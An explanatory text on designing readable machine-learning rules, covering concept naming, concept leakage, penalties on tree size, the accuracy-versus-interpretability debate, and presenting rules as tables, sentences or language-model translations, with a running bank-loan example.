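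Later work on games shows why a designer should also consider how much effort a concept saves. In one learned strategy for noughts and crosses, X looks for a move after which O can't win at once and X can win whatever O replies. To follow it, a player has to imagine every reply. Ai describes a second system whose designers supplied the concept of a pair, meaning two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its strategy for the same situation is to make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none, so the player only has to count pairs on one board.

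Ai concluded that learned strategies made people play worse when the strategies left them too much to search through and offered no shortcuts of this kind. A good concept for a loan officer would likewise replace a calculation or a search through the records with something the officer can see on the form.

### Conditions built from several features

A system can also combine features without giving the combination a name. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles*, let each condition compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The weights are sparse, which means that most of them are zero. A prediction starts from a fixed number, and each rule that applies adds or subtracts its own amount:

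f(x) = β₀ + β₁q₁(x) + … + βᵣqᵣ(x),

where qᵢ(x) is 1 if rule i applies and 0 otherwise. For a yes/no outcome, the logistic function again gives the probability.

One of their examples distinguishes genuine from forged banknotes by the variance and skewness of a processed image. A method with ordinary conditions learned these rules:

- Start with 1.46.
- If variance is above 0.295, subtract 4.58.
- If skewness is at least 0.975 and variance is between −0.918 and 0.295, subtract 12.7.

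The new method learned one rule:

- Start with 1.79.
- If 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness is at least −0.28, subtract 3.85.

Behzadimanesh and colleagues measure complexity by counting one for each rule, one for each threshold and one for each feature with a non-zero weight. The ordinary rules have a complexity of 10 (3 + 7) and the new rule has 4.

The method builds one condition at a time. It starts with a single feature and adds another only if this improves predictions enough on held-out data, up to five features. On ten data sets, its rules were less complex than ordinary rules with the same error, and less than half as complex on at least seven. Median complexity fell from 43 to 9 for wine quality, but only from 25 to 20 for car prices. At equal complexity, the method had lower error on nine of the ten data sets.

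The savings depend on a way of counting that treats multiplying a measurement by 2.81 as no harder than reading a feature's name. The method also rescales every measurement before learning, so a person would have to convert the raw figures before doing the sum. Behzadimanesh and colleagues report no test on readers. In the comparison by Huysmans and colleagues, people did worse with weighted conditions than with tables.

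The method certainly reduces the number of separate patterns, which is useful if a computer applies the rules and a person only reviews them. It helps the reader more when the sum has a meaning. "Debt − 0.5 × income is above zero" is easy to use once rewritten as "debt is more than half of income". A designer who finds learned weights close to a familiar ratio can round them, name the result and check how much accuracy changes. If no expert recognises the sum, two or three ordinary conditions may be easier to use, even though there are more of them.

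### Names that do not fit

Learning systems usually give the concepts they invent placeholder names such as "inv", which someone then has to replace. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tried using language models to do this in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*. They removed names from small logic programs and asked seven models for replacements. Four models and 14 people then scored the suggestions. The stronger models found most of the original names, but some of the mistakes would badly mislead a reader.

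A name can be broader than its concept. Eight of the 14 people gave full or half marks to "ancestor" for a relation that meant "parent". With that name, the rule for grandparents would read "an ancestor of an ancestor", which also fits great-grandparents. A name can also reverse a relation. Models mostly interpreted "divisor" as "divisible", which swaps the two numbers, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but 12 is divisible by 3. None of the model judges identified the right name, but the people did.

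Other names reveal too little. In a program for finding least common multiples, one step multiplies two numbers. The model judges preferred the name "findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate" to "multiply" for this step, although the longer name shows where the step belongs but not what it does.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better on textbook relations. Gentili and colleagues met a harder problem when they masked 24 names in real rules about chemical structure. They could not tell whether the suggested names were meaningful and concluded that a chemist should decide. Another model's approval is not enough either. When Ai and colleagues used models to explain learned programs and score the explanations, some explanations of one task scored highly despite making the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

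*How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites a finding by Avidan and Feitelson that misleading names in program code are worse than meaningless letters, because they can cause readers to misunderstand the code. In a learned rule, a reader has to look up the definition of a concept named p1 but has no obvious reason to check one named "ancestor", even if the name is wrong.

To test a name, a designer can show it to readers without the definition and ask them to sort cases by whether the name applies. The name is too broad if they accept cases that the concept excludes, and too narrow if they reject cases that it covers. The cases should include near misses, such as grandparents for a concept that means "parent", and pairs in both orders, since a name like "divisible" doesn't show which number divides the other. A designer can also show the definition without a name and count how many readers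 name it correctly. Muggleton and colleagues found that students who took longer to name a relation were generally more likely to get it wrong, and suggested that a system should offer such readers examples of the concept.

Sorting cases for one concept at a time may still not reveal that a name fits several concepts equally well. Such names are common with sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which software then describes briefly. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that many features share a description with other features, and that the average description gives only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. For example, identifying one feature among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a description that gives 7 bits leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among eight features.

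The usual scores measure whether a description predicts when its feature is active. McCann proves that these scores stay the same however many features share the description, and proposes scores that penalise descriptions that don't distinguish a feature from its neighbours. To test a concept's name with human readers, a designer can mix cases from several similar concepts and ask the readers which cases fit the name.

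### Learned concepts that carry more than their labels

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to predict the answer, such as the species. The final step is often simple enough to read as a set of weights or rules. People can also correct a concept the network got wrong and see how the answer changes.

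However, a concept's label may not describe all the information in its value. Suppose a bank's network reads application letters and gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1 for "stable job". Training might lead the network to give applicants with stable jobs 0.95 if they live where few people default and 0.75 if they live elsewhere. Both numbers correctly mean "yes", but a rule that uses the exact number also depends on the applicant's address. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that it can occur even when a model predicts the concepts accurately.

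*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If two equally common species have identical concept labels, a model that uses only those labels can identify the species correctly at most 50% of the time. A model with 80% accuracy therefore has 30 percentage points of leakage.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes two other measures. The first is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than its true value does, and the second is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. Low scores can be misleading. One of the four models tested scored almost zero on both because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts would be a poor explanation of its decisions.

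Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, used two tests that a designer could repeat. In the first, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. Labels such as "black wing" then had no connection with the pictures, so a model that relied on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 1% with 100 kinds of object. A model restricted to yes/no concepts scored 1.0%. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept labels from another AI model and passes on exact numbers, scored 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with unshuffled labels. The names of its concepts evidently had little to do with its accuracy.

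In the second test, Park replaced predicted concepts with true ones, which should improve the answers. Correcting 50 concepts raised the yes/no model's accuracy from 62.0% to 64.0% but lowered the label-free model's from 64.8% to 61.2%. This test is less conclusive because the label-free model has no yes/no values to correct, and substituting any number may reduce its accuracy.

Yes/no concepts are the simplest remedy, since they have no decimals that could encode an address. In Park's main experiments, they lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points on three sets of images, compared with passing on probabilities. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the final answer can be useful if the list of concepts is incomplete and the designer controls the leakage well, but that information about one concept inside another is always undesirable.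 When people have to read the rules, it is better to fill a gap in the list by adding the missing concept under its own name, because an officer can object to a condition about addresses only if it appears in the rule.

A yes/no concept can still respond to the wrong thing. If most black-winged birds in the training pictures sit against dark trees, the concept "black wing" may partly detect dark backgrounds, and shuffling the labels would not reveal this. The designer should also test the concept on pictures of pale-winged birds against dark trees and black-winged birds against the sky.

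## Limiting the size of the rules and measuring the cost in accuracy

After choosing the form and the concepts, the designer decides how large the rules may become. Without a limit, a learning system tends to keep adding conditions, because almost every extra condition helps the rules fit a few more past cases. To set a sensible limit, the designer needs to know what to count as size and how much each reduction in size lowers accuracy.

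### What to count

Suppose a system offers the bank two rule sets for refusing loans. Set A has two rules with five conditions each, and set B has four rules with two conditions each. No condition appears twice in the same set.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 | 4 |
| Total conditions | 10 | 8 |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 5 | 2 |
| Fewest checks needed to approve an applicant | 2 | 4 |
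| Most checks needed to approve an applicant | 10 | 8 |

The last two rows give the number of operations. An officer can approve an applicant only after finding an unmet condition in each rule. In the best case it is the first one checked, and in the worst case it is the last.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify one rule set among all those possible in the language. If there are 32 possible conditions, each takes 5 bits (2⁵ = 32), so set A takes 50 bits and set B takes 40, ignoring the bits that mark where each rule ends. Unlike a count of conditions, this measure includes the precision of numbers. If two conditions in set B also have thresholds that could take any of 1,024 values, each needs another 10 bits, and set B takes 60 bits, more than set A.

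Trees have the same problem. A tree with up to five questions in a row and a decision after each "yes" has six leaves and a depth of five, while a balanced tree with eight leaves has a depth of only three. If half of the remaining applicants get a decision at each question, the first tree takes an average of 1.9 questions per applicant, compared with 3 for the balanced tree. If only a tenth do, the first tree's average rises to 4.1.

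Any part of the rules that the designer doesn't count can grow. Rudin gives a rule list for predicting re-arrest that counts as size three because it has three rules, although they contain five conditions. The software that learned it, CORELS, penalizes each rule, so adding a second condition to a rule doesn't increase the penalty. A cap of two conditions per rule keeps individual rules from growing longer. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* limits both the length of each rule and the total number of conditions, which is safer. Rules in the form of probability tables have no conditions to count, so a system that learned rules from Bach's chorales limits their entropy instead.

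A rule set can also look small because its rules apply to few cases. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) measured coverage, the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Over 12 data sets, an earlier method called IDS produced eight rules on average, but they covered only 35% of new cases, and a default decided the rest. This does no harm if every rule leads to refusal and the default is approval, because the default then means that no rule for refusal applied. If some rules lead to approval and others to refusal, coverage this low leaves most applicants with a decision but no reason for it, and the designer should report coverage next to size.

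None of these measures shows whether people find the smaller rules easier.

### A price for each leaf

The usual way to limit size is to make the learning system pay for it. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, look for the tree with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases classified wrongly + λ × number of leaves.

The number λ is how much accuracy the designer would give up to remove one leaf. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 cases, each leaf adds as much to the score as 10 errors, so an extra leaf must correct more than 10 cases to be worth adding. A tree with four leaves and 200 errors scores 0.200 + 0.040 = 0.240. If a fifth leaf reduces the errors to 192, the score rises to 0.192 + 0.050 = 0.242, and the system rejects the leaf. If it reduces them to 188, the score falls to 0.238, and the system keeps it. For rule sets and lists, the designer can add a similar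 penalty for each rule or condition.

The penalty for each leaf, λ, also determines which exceptions the rules can contain. Hu and colleagues prove that every leaf of an optimal tree must classify at least a share λ of all cases correctly, which here means 10 of the 1,000 borrowers. Suppose eight borrowers are farmers who always repay after the harvest, but the rest of the tree would refuse them. A leaf for them could correct at most eight errors, so the system leaves it out, however reliable the pattern is. With 100,000 cases and the same λ, it would leave out a group of 800. A designer who wants such exceptions has to lower λ or add them by hand.

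The same λ limits the whole tree to about 50 leaves. A single leaf that always predicts the more common outcome is wrong at most half the time, so a tree whose leaf penalties add up to more than about 0.5 can't score better than that single leaf.

### How a greedy learner misses a smaller tree

Most software doesn't search for the tree with the lowest score. CART, a method from 1984, and the later C4.5 are greedy, which means that they take the best next step without looking further ahead:

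1. Put all the cases in one leaf.
2. Try every available condition and split the leaf on the one that best separates the outcomes.
3. Do the same in each new leaf, without reconsidering earlier splits.
4. Stop when no split helps enough, then prune branches that contribute little.

The bank's employment check, which flags an application if the form and the tax record disagree, shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 applications, with 250 for each combination of answers, so 500 need a flag. The records also show that the customer is new in 350 of the 500 mismatches and in 150 of the other 500 applications.

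Splitting on the form or the tax record alone doesn't reduce the errors, because half of the applications on each side still need a flag. Splitting on "new customer" reduces the errors from 500 to 300, so the greedy learner starts there. If new customers are spread evenly over the combinations of form and tax record, splitting next on either one again brings no immediate gain. The learner may stop there. If it continues, it has to split on both within each branch of the first split.

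| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Score with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1 | 500 | 0.51 |
| Greedy, stops after "new customer" | 2 | 300 | 0.32 |
| Greedy, continues | 8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Form first, then tax record | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first question in the best tree seems useless unless it is combined with the second. Pruning the eight-leaf tree can't produce the best tree, because removing branches leaves "new customer" as the first question.

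Greedy learners often do much better than this. Hu and colleagues compared CART and another existing method with proven optimal trees on seven data sets, and found that the trees these methods produced were often optimal or close to it. However, nobody could tell which trees were good until there was a way to find the best one.

### Proving that no better tree exists

Trying every tree soon becomes impossible. A tree is either a leaf or a question about one of p features followed by two smaller trees that don't repeat it. The number of trees with a depth of at most d is therefore

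T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)²,

with T(0, p) = 1. For ten yes/no features, this gives 5.3 million trees up to depth three and about 56 trillion up to depth four. (Hu and colleagues print a much larger number for depth four, because their formula counts branches that can't exist.) *Proper decision trees* (2025) cites a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest that constructing optimal binary trees is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

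Like the search for whole-number scores, the method of Hu and colleagues discards large groups of candidates at once. It starts with the score of a known tree, such as the one from CART, as the lowest so far. It then builds partial trees in which some leaves are final and others may still split. For each partial tree, it adds the errors in the final leaves to the penalty for all the leaves so far, assuming that the open leaves will end up with no errors. No tree that grows from the partial one can score below this bound. If the bound is not below the lowest score so far, the search drops the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

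Suppose the search has already found the four-leaf tree for the employment check, which scores 0.04, and now considers trees that start with "new customer". If it makes either leaf final, that leaf contributes 150 errors, and the bound is at least 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. If it splits both leaves, the tree has at least four leaves and scores at least 0.04. The search can therefore rule out all 81 trees that start with this question, because none can score below 0.04.

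Other bounds speed up the search. If two applicants have identical records but different outcomes, every tree must misclassify one of them, so the search can count that error in advance. Hu and colleagues found that this bound and one based on looking a single split ahead had by far the largest effects, cutting the search time by a factor of at least 100. On records of 7,215 people released from jail, with 12 features, the search found the best tree after about 5% of its running time and spent the rest proving that no other tree was better. The tree classified 66.9% of the cases correctly.

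The proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the yes/no conditions the designer supplied. If the useful income threshold is 27,000 but the only income condition is "below 20,000", the optimal tree will still miss it. A tree that is optimal on past cases also may not be the most accurate on new ones. As with point scores, the proof still helps with diagnosis, because if an optimal tree predicts badly, the problem is the conditions or the size limit.

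### Drawing the curve of accuracy against size

A designer rarely knows the right λ in advance. It is easier to see what each size can achieve and then choose:

1. Divide the data into three parts.
2. For each size limit, learn the best model from the first part.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on the second part and plot it against size.
4. Remove every model that another one beats on size or accuracy without being worse on the other.
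5. Choose a model from those that remain and measure its accuracy once on the third part.

The third part is necessary because the winner of a comparison among many models is often partly lucky. The models that survive the fourth step form the Pareto frontier. The bank's results might look like this:

| Leaves | Accuracy on the second part |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 81.5% |
| 6 | 86.0% |
| 8 | 86.4% |
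| 12 | 86.3% |
| 20 | 85.1% |

The eight-leaf tree is both smaller and more accurate than the trees with 12 and 20 leaves, so there is no reason to choose either of those. Six leaves is a sensible choice. If the second part has 1,000 cases, the eight-leaf tree gets only four more of them right than the six-leaf tree, which could easily be chance.

Varying λ instead of setting a limit can miss parts of this curve. Suppose that the error rates on the training data are also 20%, 18.5% and 14% for two, four and six leaves. The four-leaf tree has a lower score than the two-leaf tree only if λ is below 0.0075, and a lower score than the six-leaf tree only if λ is above 0.0225. No λ satisfies both conditions, so minimising the penalised objective never produces the four-leaf tree. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* notes that any weighted sum of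 two goals has this weakness where the frontier is not convex. If the form on the officer's desk has room for only four outcomes, the designer should set a hard limit.

### Must legible models be less accurate?

If the curve of accuracy against model size flattens early, a small model is almost as accurate as a large one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, wrote in 2001 that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." In a 2018 paper, Rudin called it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argued that for structured data with meaningful features, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared.

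Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest, which had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. A project on failures in New York City's electrical grid is more persuasive. On a fixed data set, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Readable models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting them improved predictions significantly.

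Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Breiman had pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a class F for which

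L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ,

where L is the error on the training data and θ is the tolerance. If the best tree has 14% errors and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree with at most 15%. The argument is that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noise makes the set of models that perform about equally well large. Borrowers with identical records may still have different outcomes because one loses a job or falls ill. A complex model can fit these accidents in past data, but they don't recur, so it does worse on new cases. The designer then has to use a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. If even simpler models can approximate the models in this class, some of those simpler models will be accurate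 too.

The argument can fail in several ways. Rudin accepts that it may not hold to the same extent for problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model can keep gaining accuracy from fine detail. The simple class must also be able to approximate the complex one. If the bank's losses depend on whether an applicant has at least ten of twenty warning signs, a short rule set that can only join signs with "and" will be wrong about many applicants. Having many models isn't enough either, since thousands of slight variations on one neural network may include nothing simpler. Because the definition compares models with the best in their own class, a large set of nearly equal trees doesn't show that any tree matches a network.

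As a quick check, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods before searching for a simple model. If very different methods perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is worthwhile. They also used 52 public data sets to measure the share of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. As they allowed deeper trees or more complex formulas, the error at first fell while this share stayed about the same or grew. Beyond some point, the error barely changed and the share shrank. They found that this turning point was often a good choice of model size.

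Part of the dispute is about what "simple" means. According to Rudin, Breiman probably had in mind linear models and trees from CART, which he gave an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin also counts optimised trees and additive models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Additive models can represent patterns that linear ones can't, so Breiman and Rudin could both be right about the models they meant.

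The choice between two equally accurate models still matters to the people assessed with them. If each model misclassifies about 15% of applicants, the two can disagree on up to 30% of them. The designer should therefore choose among models of nearly equal accuracy for stated reasons, such as which conditions an applicant can check or dispute.

### What recent comparisons found

The largest recent comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because it includes only interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 216 real tabular data sets. On the 137 that involved predicting a number, learned formulas and additive models with flexible curves did best and linear models did worst, which supports Rudin's view that linear models are often too simple. On the other 79, which involved choosing between two classes, additive models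 had a slight lead and one older method did badly, but the rest overlapped too much to rank reliably.

Billa and colleagues also compared optimal trees with greedy ones on the two-class tasks. The optimal trees were much smaller and predicted slightly less well, but took roughly 100 times as long to learn. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) had called optimising trees as fast as CART builds them a lofty goal, and it is evidently still distant. The slightly worse predictions may be partly due to the scoring, because the benchmark used the F1 score, which depends on how well a model finds the positive cases, whereas the usual objective for optimal trees counts all errors equally.

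Antony and colleagues compared their rule sets with a random forest, a more complex model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 12 data sets that included medical records, bank marketing, spam and wine quality. Their method starts with between 160 and 1,530 candidate rules, depending on the data set, and keeps those that are accurate and short. It then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most cases to the final set and discards candidates that overlap with it too much. The resulting sets had seven rules on average, with at most four conditions each, and covered 97% of new cases. They were at least as accurate as the forest on eight data sets and two or three percentage points less accurate on the other four.

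These margins may be too favourable to the rules. Antony and colleagues limited the forest's trees to a depth of three to seven, and a less restricted forest might have been more accurate. They took the candidate rules from another kind of tree ensemble, gradient boosting, but did not report its accuracy. Comparing the rules with that ensemble would have measured more directly how much accuracy was lost by selecting only a few of them.

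*NeuroRule* comes closest to measuring the price of a size limit by itself. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, trained a small neural network on three sets of clinical data, then evolved rule sets to imitate it. The evolutionary search creates many rule sets, combines and alters them at random, and favours the best. In some runs, only agreement with the network counted. In others, the search also favoured fewer conditions. The networks learned from the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, without the patients who had extreme values. These are the averages over ten runs for the 90% version, tested on new patients from the middle range:

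| Data | Conditions, no size goal | Conditions, size goal | Accuracy, no size goal | Accuracy, size goal | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 73.3 | 1.9 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Heart disease | 75.0 | 6.5 | 87.6% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Diabetes | 101.2 | 13.9 | 71.2% | 71.6% | 72.6% |

Across the nine combinations of data and range, the size goal changed the rules' accuracy by between −0.8 and +2.3 percentage points. Most of the conditions in the large rule sets were therefore useless for prediction. The network was still more accurate than the short rules in eight of the nine combinations, by 0.7 to 5.3 points.

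The order reversed for patients with extreme values, where the short rules did better in seven of the nine combinations, once by 16.6 points, and worse in two, once by 5.7 points. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules extrapolate better because they capture general principles. That is plausible, but the network was small and used standard settings, and one designed for unusual patients might have done better.

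Imitating the network also had no clear benefit when rule size was taken into account. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved other rule sets directly from the patients' outcomes, with the same size goal. In the middle range, the direct rules were more accurate in five of the nine combinations and the imitations in four. The paper describes the imitations as consistently shorter, but its figures show that they were longer in three combinations. For data like these, learning short rules directly is simpler and gives the bank or hospital a rule that is itself the model.

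These rules take more work to apply than the number of conditions suggests. A condition can multiply a measurement by a number, raise it to a power or compare it with another measurement. If several rules apply, the reader has to add up their weights to find the winning class.

On noisy data in tables, a few short rules can come within about three percentage points of a forest's accuracy. They usually come within about three points of a small network's, though one gap was more than five. These results support Rudin's claim that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but they don't show that short rules never lose accuracy, and none of the studies tested images or text. A designer can measure the loss for a particular problem by training the strongest complex model available as a benchmark, even if nobody will use it for decisions. If that model is two points more accurate, the short rules would make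 about 200 more errors per 10,000 applicants. The bank can weigh these against the mistakes that officers would make with a model they can't check.

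## Putting rules into sentences and pictures

Once a system has learned rules of an acceptable size, the designer has to decide what readers will see. The same rule can appear as a formula, a sentence, a table or a diagram, and a correct conversion changes no decisions. As a formula, the loan policy from the earlier comparison of forms is

refuse ↔ ¬guarantor ∧ (low income ∨ missed payment).

In words, the bank refuses applicants who have no guarantor and have a low income, a missed payment, or both. A diagram of this rule could have three overlapping circles, one for each fact, with shading over the area where the bank refuses.

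If readers misapply a rule when it is written as a formula but not when it is shown as a table, the designer can keep the rule and use the table. Changing the presentation doesn't always help, though. People who judged temporal formulas were about as accurate when the formulas were shown as symbols as when they were shown as text or a tree.

### Lining up the conditions

Suppose the bank has these three rules:

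- If income is low and debt is high, refuse.
- If savings are low and debt is high, refuse.
- If the customer is new, savings are low and income is low, refuse.

The same rules fit in a table with one column per feature:

| Income | Debt | Savings | Customer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | | | refuse |
| | high | low | | refuse |
| low | | low | new | refuse |

A reader who wants to find every rule that involves savings has to go through the whole list, but in a table with one column per feature, they only have to check the savings column. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) calls this table layout feature alignment. The designer can also choose the order of the rules, the order of the features, and whether conditions appear as words or as small graphics. For example, a graphic for "medium or high" could be a row of three cells with the last two filled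 in.

Yuan and colleagues tested alignment and graphics with 18 rules about eight features. The rules came from diabetes data, but people in a pilot study had guessed answers from general knowledge, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease. The analysis covered 303 people in four groups of 73 to 78. One kind of question asked for the most common prediction among the rules that matched a person with, say, high calcium. The other asked for the most common value of a mineral among the rules that predicted high risk. People who saw ordinary, unaligned text took about 40 seconds per question. The other groups saved this much time on average:

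| Presentation | Finding the most common prediction | Finding the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned words | 18.4 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Aligned graphics | 19.4 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Aligned graphics and words | 18.6 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

Accuracy was high in every group and within three percentage points of the accuracy for unaligned text. Alignment made people faster but not noticeably more accurate, and graphics brought a small further gain on the second kind of question.

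These questions required people to compare rules, which is more like an auditor's work than a loan officer's. Nobody had to work out the decision for a complete case. Every group also saw the rules in the same order, with high-risk predictions at the top and the most frequently used features on the left, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordering helps. An aligned table takes more space because it needs a column for every feature, even if most rules use only two or three.

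Earlier comparisons suggest that the best layout depends on the question. Huysmans and colleagues found tables best for several tasks, but Yuan and colleagues cite two studies with different results. Subramanian and colleagues found that trees supported decisions better than tables. In 1986, Vessey and Weber found that structured text was better than both trees and tables for identifying the conditions that lead to a given action.

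A tree can have aligned features too. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) presents one in which every condition on the same feature sits in the same column. After some training, 24 students with experience of machine learning used it to answer ten questions, and at least 22 answered each one correctly. The layout is evidently learnable, but the study had no comparison group, so the layout may be no better than a list.

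### One sentence, two rules

Sentences need no training in notation, but they can be ambiguous in ways that formulas are not. Take the instruction "Refuse applicants with no guarantor and a low income or a missed payment." It has two natural readings:

- Refuse applicants who have no guarantor and who also have either a low income or a missed payment.
- Refuse applicants who have both no guarantor and a low income, and refuse anyone with a missed payment.

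An applicant who has a guarantor but missed a payment gets the loan under the first reading and is refused under the second. Brackets prevent this confusion in the formula, and in English the designer can use a list or begin with "If there is no guarantor".

A designer can test whether a sentence still matches its rule by translating it back:

1. Give the sentence to someone who hasn't seen the formal rule, along with a list of the conditions they may use.
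2. Ask them to write a formal rule from it.
3. Apply both rules to held-out cases, which are cases that the system did not learn from.
4. Count the cases in which the decisions differ.

For n cases x₁ to xₙ, the disagreement rate between the original rule r and the new rule r′ is

D = (number of cases where r(xᵢ) ≠ r′(xᵢ)) / n.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 held-out applicants have a guarantor and 60 of those 600 missed a payment. If the translator chooses the second reading, the rules disagree on exactly those 60 people, so D is 6%. Looking at those cases also helps the designer find the ambiguous phrase, because all of them have a guarantor and a missed payment.

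One translator may happen to choose the intended reading, so it is safer to ask several people who work independently. A language model can also translate the sentence, but if the rule is well known, the model may reproduce it from memory, which could hide a fault in the sentence. Testing on a sample can miss rare cases. If the readings differ for one applicant in 200, a sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing no such applicant (0.995²⁰⁰). With three yes/no facts, the designer can check all eight combinations. For larger rules, a SAT solver can search for a possible case where the two versions differ.

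### Language models as translators

Language models can write the sentences in the first place. *Rule2Text* (2025) tested three models on rules from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as "Ada lives in Paris". A typical rule of this kind might be:

```
lives_in(X, Y) :- married_to(X, Z), lives_in(Z, Y).
```

A good translation of a rule is "If someone's spouse lives in a place, that person lives there too." Translations were most accurate and readable when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step and gave the type of each variable, such as person or place. Human ratings of accuracy and clarity were encouraging, but complex rules were still difficult to translate.

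A second paper, also titled *Rule2Text* (2025), found promising agreement between a language model's ratings and those of people. It also found that training models further on sample translations raised their ROUGE score from 0.02 to 0.78 in one specialised field. ROUGE measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text. It is a poor test of whether a translation is correct, because "refuse if there is a guarantor" shares nearly all its words with "refuse if there is no guarantor". Translating the sentence back into a rule would expose the error.

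A fluent translation of a rule can still omit how often the rule holds. If the rule about spouses holds for 80% of couples in the data, the sentence above makes it sound as if it holds for all of them. Probabilistic rules about music lose information in the same way when put into words.

### Rules that exist only as sentences

A language model can also study data and propose a rule directly in English, with no formal version. English is the most expressive rule language because a condition can be anything that words can describe, such as "the applicant's letter sounds evasive". But the rule has no fixed output until a person or model interprets it. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of rule learning with language models, says such rules are hard to evaluate because of this ambiguity.

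*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on records of people choosing the better of two AI responses. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices. For each pair of responses, a model then judged whether each principle applied and, if so, which response it favoured. The two main ways to reach a final choice were to have a language model read the whole list of principles and choose, or to have a program take a majority vote of the separate principles.

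Accuracy was the share of held-out pairs for which the final choice matched the person's, so guessing would give 50%. Agreement was the share for which two methods made the same choice, which is 1 − D. Clifford and colleagues also tried a procedure that discarded weak principles early and rewrote mediocre ones using examples of their successes and failures. These are averages over three data sets and six sets of models:

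| | Original principles | Improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two methods | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, even though they used the same list. A model that reads the list can give some principles more weight than others and apply preferences that aren't on the list, so some of its accuracy may not come from the written principles. After the improvements, the majority vote was nearly as accurate as the model, and a person can check its result by counting the votes.

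The individual principles were ambiguous too. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which response it favoured. One model agreed with its own earlier answers 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore due to inconsistency within a single model rather than differences between models.

Rules that people write have the same weakness. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles for Anthropic's Claude models and asked five other language models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict standard, since five judges who each independently depart from the usual verdict 10% of the time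 would fail to be unanimous in 41% of cases (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵). But for two rules, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

The models often had to choose between a narrow and a broad reading. Under a rule to minimise harm, for instance, a hurtful but physically harmless reply passes if "harm" means only injury and fails if it includes distress. He et al. took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all the models to follow the same principle of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly. For each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no such principle.

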